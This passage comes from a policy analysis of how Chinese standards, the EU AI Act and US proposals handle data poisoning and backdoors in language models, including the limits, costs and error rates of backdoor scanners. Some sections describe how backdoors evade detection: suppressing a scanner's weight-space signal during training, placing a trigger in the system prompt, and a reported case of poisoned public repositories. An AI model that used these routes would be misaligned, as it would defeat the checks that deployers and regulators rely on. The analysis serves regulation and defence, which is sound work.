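A companion standard makes the second reading more likely. SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652-2025) requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, which limits Chinese text, for example, to 100 sources. Nobody could build a web corpus under this rule if every website counted as a separate source.

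### Poison and backdoors in the 2025 standards

Unlike the 2024 document, both 2025 standards deal with deliberate tampering. The companion standard recommends that developers test their training data for poison and repair or remove any poisoned data they find. It describes how an attacker might add many mislabelled or irrelevant examples to make the model worse in general, or add examples with particular features to make it give wrong outputs for particular data. The second attack, as described, is close to a backdoor.

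This is only a recommendation, however. An assessor checks the system logs for signs that the developer identified and dealt with poisoned data, but a developer who did neither can still comply. The final text still goes further than the draft, SAMR's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), which listed data poisoning as a risk but had no requirement aimed specifically at it.

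The main standard has a firmer, mandatory rule for finished models. The provider "shall" regularly inspect the model for backdoors and promptly deal with any it finds, for example by fine-tuning or by machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget part of what it learned. An assessor checks this by reading the provider's technical plans, which must include measures for detecting backdoors, and its training records, which must show that the provider carried out those measures.

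The table compares these rules with the tests for content in the two 2025 standards.

| What the provider checks | Amount to examine | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content in a source | A random sample of no fixed size | At most 5% of the content |
| Illegal content in the corpus, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Illegal content in the corpus, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
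| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Refusal of forbidden questions | 300 questions | 95% refused |
| Poison in the training data (optional) | Not specified | None |
| Backdoors in the model | Not specified | None |

The standard doesn't specify a method, define "regularly" or set a minimum recall, so a provider could meet the backdoor rule with a scanner that finds almost nothing, as long as it runs the scanner regularly and keeps the results. The standard also doesn't require proof that a repair has worked, although the TrojAI programme found no reliable way to repair language models.

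Still, leaving a pass mark out of the rule may have been sensible. A pass mark would require testing each scanner on a set of models with known backdoors, and scanners that did well on one set of TrojAI models often did badly on the next. Even without a pass mark, the rule requires companies to try to find backdoors.

The record-keeping rules may prove more useful against poison than the inspection rules. Under the companion standard, developers must label each batch of training data so that they can trace its contents, and must store the web address of every sample they took from a website. If someone later found a backdoor, an investigator could use these records to list every training sample from a suspicious domain, but the records wouldn't help anyone find the backdoor.

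These rules are harder to apply to companies that build a service on someone else's model, because they may never have seen most of its training data. The 2024 document required them to use a model that had been through the filing process. The draft of its successor dropped this requirement but kept the duty to inspect for backdoors. For a company that downloads an open-weight model, that inspection may be the only one of these checks that covers what the model learned in pretraining.

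### How binding the Chinese standards are

The T in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which has no legal force of its own. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the May 2024 draft of GB/T 45654 for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise expected the standard to become binding in practice, because developers use it to prepare the documents they need for approval.

How much this matters depends on whether the filing works as a registration or a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes two scholars who disagree. Angela Huyue Zhang says lawyers have observed that many firms now only have to register their assessments with the local regulator and don't need a licence. Matt Sheehan says regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. If Sheehan is right, a company that ignores the recommended standard may not be allowed to launch.

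Developers mostly do their own testing. They may hire an outside assessor, but according to Bit Wise, people in the industry say that practically nobody does. Under the 2024 document, at least three responsible people must sign a self-assessment, including the company's legal representative. The document also lets a company report an unmet requirement if it explains why. The company's overall result is then "partially met", and the document doesn't say that the regulator must reject it, even if the unmet requirement is a numerical test.

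Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies can use forbidden training data and hide it from the regulator. Several Chinese lawyers also said that the rules on tracing data were hard to enforce. A research centre at Georgetown University, which translated the 2025 standard into English, doubts in its introduction that China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

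The authorities run their own tests before a model's release, and provincial offices often expect better results than the standard requires. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises developers to show that their models refuse at least 97% of forbidden questions instead of the standard's 95%. These stricter expectations concern what the model says. Bit Wise lists three documents that developers submit with an application: the rules for labelling data, the list of blocked keywords and the set of test questions. None of them would show whether the developer had looked for poison. If the official tests also consist of questions, they are unlikely to include an attacker's trigger.

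China has put off turning such rules into a general law. China Briefing reports that it removed a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda. The standards committee kept publishing guides and drafts in 2026. One of these documents sorts AI applications by risk, and the government could later attach binding duties to its categories.

### Article 15 of the European AI Act

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which will be binding, explicitly addresses the poisoning of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack. The attacks include data poisoning, which the Act defines as an attempt to manipulate the training data, and model poisoning, an attempt to manipulate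 "pre-trained components used in training". The provision covers backdoors planted by either route, although it doesn't use the word "backdoor".

The Act's mention of pretrained components matters because many companies start from a model they have downloaded. The maker of a high-risk hiring system has to consider whether measures against backdoors in such a model are appropriate, and can't simply say that a backdoor was already there when it acquired the model.

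The article requires security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it sets no sample size, error rate or pass mark for detecting poison. A small company could argue that searching the weights of a large language model is not appropriate when no reliable method exists. The European Commission's summary of the article, which is not legally binding, omits the words "where appropriate" and so sounds stricter than the law.

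Other parts of Article 15 involve more measurement. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. These benchmarks could one day include poisoned models. For now, *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also treats the article as a duty to take measures. Its checklist for showing compliance consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness tests.

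Article 15(5) also begins with a duty to resist "unauthorised third parties". That phrase fits an outsider who posts poisoned pages or tampers with a published model better than it fits a dishonest supplier like the one in Goldwasser and colleagues' loan example. If that supplier is also the provider that has to comply with the Act, the attacker is responsible for defending the system.

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

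The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and large chatbots do not count as high-risk systems merely because of their size. A Code of Practice from July 2025, which developers can sign voluntarily, describes how to follow these rules. Its security chapter applies only to the most capable models and includes a commitment to check training data for signs of tampering, but it sets no standard for passing the check. The check is listed among the safeguards against insiders, so its wording fits an employee altering a dataset better than a web page that was already poisoned when a crawler copied it.

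### American guidance, audits and promises

The most specific American text on poisoning is the non-binding guidance on AI data security that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with its Australian and other partners in May 2025. It treats poisoned data as one of the main risks and describes both of the attacks that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. Its advice includes checking hashes, searching for anomalies before training and asking suppliers for assurances about their data.

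The White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump signed with the heads of six technology companies, is also voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These are ways to supervise a company, not tests that a model has to pass. They could include a search for poison or backdoors if the company's own controls call for one.

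Illinois has also chosen audits, in a law called SB 315. An audit can make a duty to take measures more credible, because someone other than the developer checks whether the developer did what it said it would. Audits work much less well as a substitute for testing. An auditor can confirm that a company scanned its model on a certain date and that the scanner found nothing, but would need a better scanner than the company's to confirm that the model has no backdoor. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its promises also has nothing to report if the company never promised to look for backdoors.

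## A compulsory scan before deployment

China requires providers to inspect their models for backdoors but lets them choose the method. A stricter law could require a model to pass an outside test before anyone relies on it. At the end of the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues made a similar recommendation, that an "AI Red Team" or certification body "rigorously test AI models before deployment in critical systems". (A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses.) Their advice is for organisations, though, and they don't say what result should keep a model out of use.

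### Proposals in the United States

A U.S. Senate bill from June 2026 would make testing compulsory for some military AI. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Gillibrand, covers "high-consequence" uses such as lethal targeting and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department could not use AI in these ways until a very senior official confirmed in writing that the department had taken up to eight steps. One is realistic "developmental and operational testing and evaluation", "including adversarial conditions where feasible". None of the eight steps is a scan for backdoors, though the testing could include one. The bill does count poisoned training data and the discovery of a backdoor as security incidents.

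According to The Star's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the Trump administration in May to make larger developers pass a safety review before they could win government contracts. The review would check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons. Testers can do that by giving the model tasks, without knowing any trigger, so the review would probably miss a backdoor.

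Another approach puts the duty on the buyer. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security practices, has a requirement that an organisation "inspects downloaded AI models before use" and acts on the results "as necessary". The purpose is to find exploitable vulnerabilities. A backdoor is one, but a company could probably comply by running a malware scanner, which can't detect backdoors.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy paper concerned with backdoors, recommends voluntary standards instead of mandatory audits, so that companies can choose protections that suit their risks. Government buyers could use the standards as a benchmark.

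### Why the market may not provide it

One argument for making scans compulsory is that few buyers can see how a model was trained. Another is that a single attack can do widespread damage. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that language models are so expensive to train that people share and reuse them, so an attacker who compromises one popular model can reach everyone who builds on it.

The supplier bears little of the harm. If a backdoored model approves bad loans, the bank loses the money. The supplier suffers only if someone finds the backdoor and traces it to the supplier, which is unlikely if the attacker hid it well. A single buyer also has little reason to pay for a thorough scan that would benefit all the others, though one compulsory scan could serve every buyer.

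Few attacks are known, so it is unclear how much harm a law would prevent. Banerjee and Aarne cite one from 2025. They write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the developers of DeepSeek R1 used for training, and that users could then get past the model's safeguards. If they are right, text planted on the web has already given a released model a backdoor. But their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and the researchers who tried TrojAI's methods on public models found no coordinated attack.

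### Most flagged models would be clean

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 models:

- 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 95 of them;
- 99,900 are clean, and the scanner flags 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, or 1.9%, have a backdoor. A law that banned every flagged model would ban about 53 clean ones for each backdoored one. In general, if p is the share of models with a backdoor,

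share of flagged models with a backdoor = recall × p ÷ (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

A pass is more informative. Of the 94,910 models the scanner clears, five have a backdoor, so a model that passes has a risk of about 1 in 19,000, down from 1 in 1,000. This holds only if the scanner catches 95% of the backdoors that attackers use, which nobody has shown for any scanner.

Limiting the law to critical systems would help in two ways. First, there would be fewer false alarms. A defence ministry that scans 40 models can expect about two, and specialists could spend weeks on each. Second, attackers probably prefer critical systems, so backdoors may be more common in them. If 1 model in 20 had a backdoor, half of the alarms would be real.

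A second test helps even more if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it has the same error rates and the inspector rejects a model only when both tests flag it, the false-positive rate drops to 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, while recall falls only to 95% × 95%, or about 90%.

| Models with a backdoor | Flagged models that have one, one test | Flagged models that have one, two independent tests |
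|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 78% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% | 95% |

Real scanners are unlikely to make independent errors. A natural trojan, for example, could cause a false alarm in any scanner that searches for triggers. If the second test also flags half of the clean models that the first wrongly flags, the 27% in the top row falls to 3.5%. The tests should therefore work in different ways. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of one team, but the benefit of combining detectors was less consistent on the holdout models than on the test models.

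If the scanner produces a suspected trigger, the best second test may be for a person to put it into prompts and see what the model does. That would settle many cases where the behaviour is obviously hostile.

### The cost of scanning and rescanning

Platforms can already scan for malicious code on a large scale. *ModelShield*, a scanner described in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), loads and runs each model and monitors what it does to the computer. It found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face, some of which no other scanner in the comparison had caught. It took a median of 12.34 seconds per model, not counting the download, and one copy could process about 4,856 models a day. At that rate, 206 copies could check a repository of a million models in a day.

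Searching for an unknown trigger can take far longer. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes a search for backdoors that make a model's answers needlessly long and therefore expensive. Like Li and colleagues' trigger search, it starts with single tokens and extends the best ones. Searching up to two tokens takes about 21 times as long as the first pass over the vocabulary, and searching up to three takes about 51 times as long.

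If the first pass took ten minutes on one processor, the three-token search would take 8.5 hours. A hospital or an army with one model to check could run it overnight, but scanning a million models would take nearly 1,000 processors a year. Computing time is therefore a serious objection to scanning whole repositories this way, but a weak one to scanning a few critical models, unless they are much larger than the models in these experiments.

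The inspector also has to repeat the scan whenever the model changes. A certificate can include the scanned file's hash, but any fine-tuning changes the file and could add a backdoor. A company that updates its model weekly would need 52 scans a year.

A quicker check might be enough for these updates. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of a trusted original. It scores each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary by how unusual the change is compared with the changes in clean fine-tuned models, and the top-ranked token is often part of the trigger. The method never runs the suspect model, and it runs the original only once, reusing the result for every later check. A law could require one thorough scan to check that the original is clean, then a quick comparison after each update.

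Even an up-to-date certificate covers only the weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that someone could put a backdoor's trigger in the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. The trigger would then activate the backdoor in every conversation without any change to the weights the inspector approved.

### Who gets to see the weights

Anyone can download and scan an open-weight model without the supplier's cooperation. But the person who uploaded it may be anonymous or live in another country, so a legal duty to scan would have to fall on the hosting platform or on the organisation that uses the model.

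The supplier of a closed model is easy to identify, but the weights are private. Banerjee and Aarne consider tests that only send queries inadequate for finding even basic backdoors, so a useful law would have to give inspectors access to the weights. Developers have good reason to resist, because anyone who copies the weights has the whole model. The Senate bill lists the theft of weights as a security incident. An agency that held the weights of every leading model would be an obvious target for spies.

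A developer could keep its weights on its premises by running an inspector's scanner on an isolated machine, as NIST did with the teams' detectors in TrojAI's sealed tests. The inspector would then need proof that the developer had scanned the model it sells and not a clean substitute. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking regularly that a model in use still matches the hash of an approved version, ideally through hardware that resists tampering.

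The US government already has some experience reviewing closed models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviews models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, The Star reports. These reviews are voluntary, so a company could presumably withdraw if the center asked for more access than the company wanted to give.

### What counts as a pass

A scan produces a score or a verdict, and the law has to say which results are good enough. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows how awkward this can be. Its scanner took between 6.6 and 145.6 seconds per model file and could call it backdoored, suspicious or clean. The test set had five backdoored files and 17 clean ones:

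| Verdict | Backdoored files | Clean files |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 4 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 1 | 17 |
| Clean | 0 | 0 |

If the law required a verdict of "clean", all 22 files would fail. If it banned only files with a verdict of "backdoored", the 17 clean files would pass, but so would one backdoored file. According to the paper, these counts do not estimate accuracy, because the researchers had refined the scanner's rules on the same collection.

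A regulator would want better evidence before it banned anything. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, the regulator would have to run it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Showing with the same confidence that recall is above 95% would require the scanner to catch all 59 backdoored models in a test. The test models would also have to resemble the ones the law covers. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and they call for detectors that cope better with differences in how developers train their models. Otherwise, a company's model could fail the scan because of a harmless technical choice.

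A published test also loses value once suppliers can tune their models to it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tests an attack on its own method and finds that someone who knows what the method measures can suppress the signal during training without weakening the backdoor. An honest supplier may legitimately keep adjusting a clean model until a false alarm disappears, but its pass is then weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt.

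Keeping the test secret would slow this down, but then a company that failed could not check whether the result was fair. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the scanner's measured error rates, keep the scanner and its test models secret, replace them regularly and limit the number of attempts. None of this would help against the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable. Microsoft advises against treating its scanner as a "silver bullet" and recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

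### Records instead of a scan

The main alternative is a process duty, which regulates how a company makes and protects a model. The United States has already chosen this for military suppliers. Section 1513 of its defence law for 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework that covers data poisoning, tampering and insider threats, and then to make contractors follow it. *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the framework will become part of the defence contracting rules and of an existing certification scheme for contractors.

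The neighbouring Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address data poisoning, among other risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) adds that the policy must include standards for testing and auditing the integrity of AI systems. These standards could one day require a backdoor scan, but the law leaves that decision to the department.

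ARI, which supports such rules, says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that they give vendors a market incentive to guard against stolen models and poisoned training data. Unlike a scan, a process duty doesn't need a reliable detector, so it can start now.

Banerjee and Aarne describe what good records would include. A developer would store the web address and date of every page it collected, note which model wrote any synthetic data, and log each filter or other change it applied. More than one person would have to approve a change to a dataset, and the storage system would prevent anyone from altering old entries. TrendAI, a security company, proposes in *Exploiting Trust in Open Source AI* that hosting platforms also enforce digital signatures on models, so users can tell if someone has changed a model since its release.

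Records and scans are useful against different attacks:

| Attack | What a scan could do | What records could do |
|---|---|---|
| A crawler copies a poisoned page | Find the backdoor, if the scanner can detect that type | Show where the page came from, once someone suspects it |
| An employee alters the training data | The same | Show who made the change |
| An intruder swaps the finished model | Find a backdoor only if someone scans the new file | Reveal the swap when the hashes don't match |
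| The supplier plants a backdoor | Miss it, if the supplier hid it well | Little, if the supplier also writes the records |

A company could keep perfect records of a poisoned page and still train on it. The records are also expensive. The most thorough approach would be to save the model after every training step, so that an auditor could see when it changed. One copy of a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes 14 gigabytes, so saving 100,000 steps would take 1.4 million gigabytes. Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a major bottleneck. They add that training doesn't give exactly the same result twice, so an auditor who repeated it might still be unable to rule out tampering. Even the simpler measures slow developers down, which Banerjee and Aarne believe is why companies don't adopt them.

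Congress shared some of these concerns. In Section 1513, it told the Secretary to weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the security benefits, and to tailor the requirements narrowly. A contractor could use either instruction to argue for a lighter duty.

The same defence law may also lead to compulsory tests. ARI says Section 1533 sets up a team to write mandatory assessment requirements for the department's AI models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, doubts that the assessments will focus on safety as much as the text suggests. It sees more agreement between Congress and the Pentagon on cybersecurity, so the process duty in Section 1513 may be more likely to be enforced.

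### Testing the defences

A regulator could also test a developer's defences by attacking them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers plant known malicious samples in their own data to check that the filters catch them. A law could require this test and set a pass mark, since whoever planted the samples can calculate the share caught. A filter that caught 990 of 1,000 would have a measured recall of 99% for that type of poison, but the result would be little evidence of how well it catches types that nobody planted.

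They also want the government to organise larger exercises in which security firms try to poison leading models. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year, and two or three more in the second. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers of the most advanced models if they have large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure. The government would keep the detailed results secret but share general lessons with the other companies.

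The attackers would work on a copy of the developer's training system, because poisoning a real training run could ruin a model that cost millions. Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure that a copy would be realistic enough. They are also unsure how to run such an exercise for poison in pretraining data, since later training may remove the backdoor before anyone can test for it. This is the attack that outsiders can most easily attempt, by publishing pages for a crawler to find.
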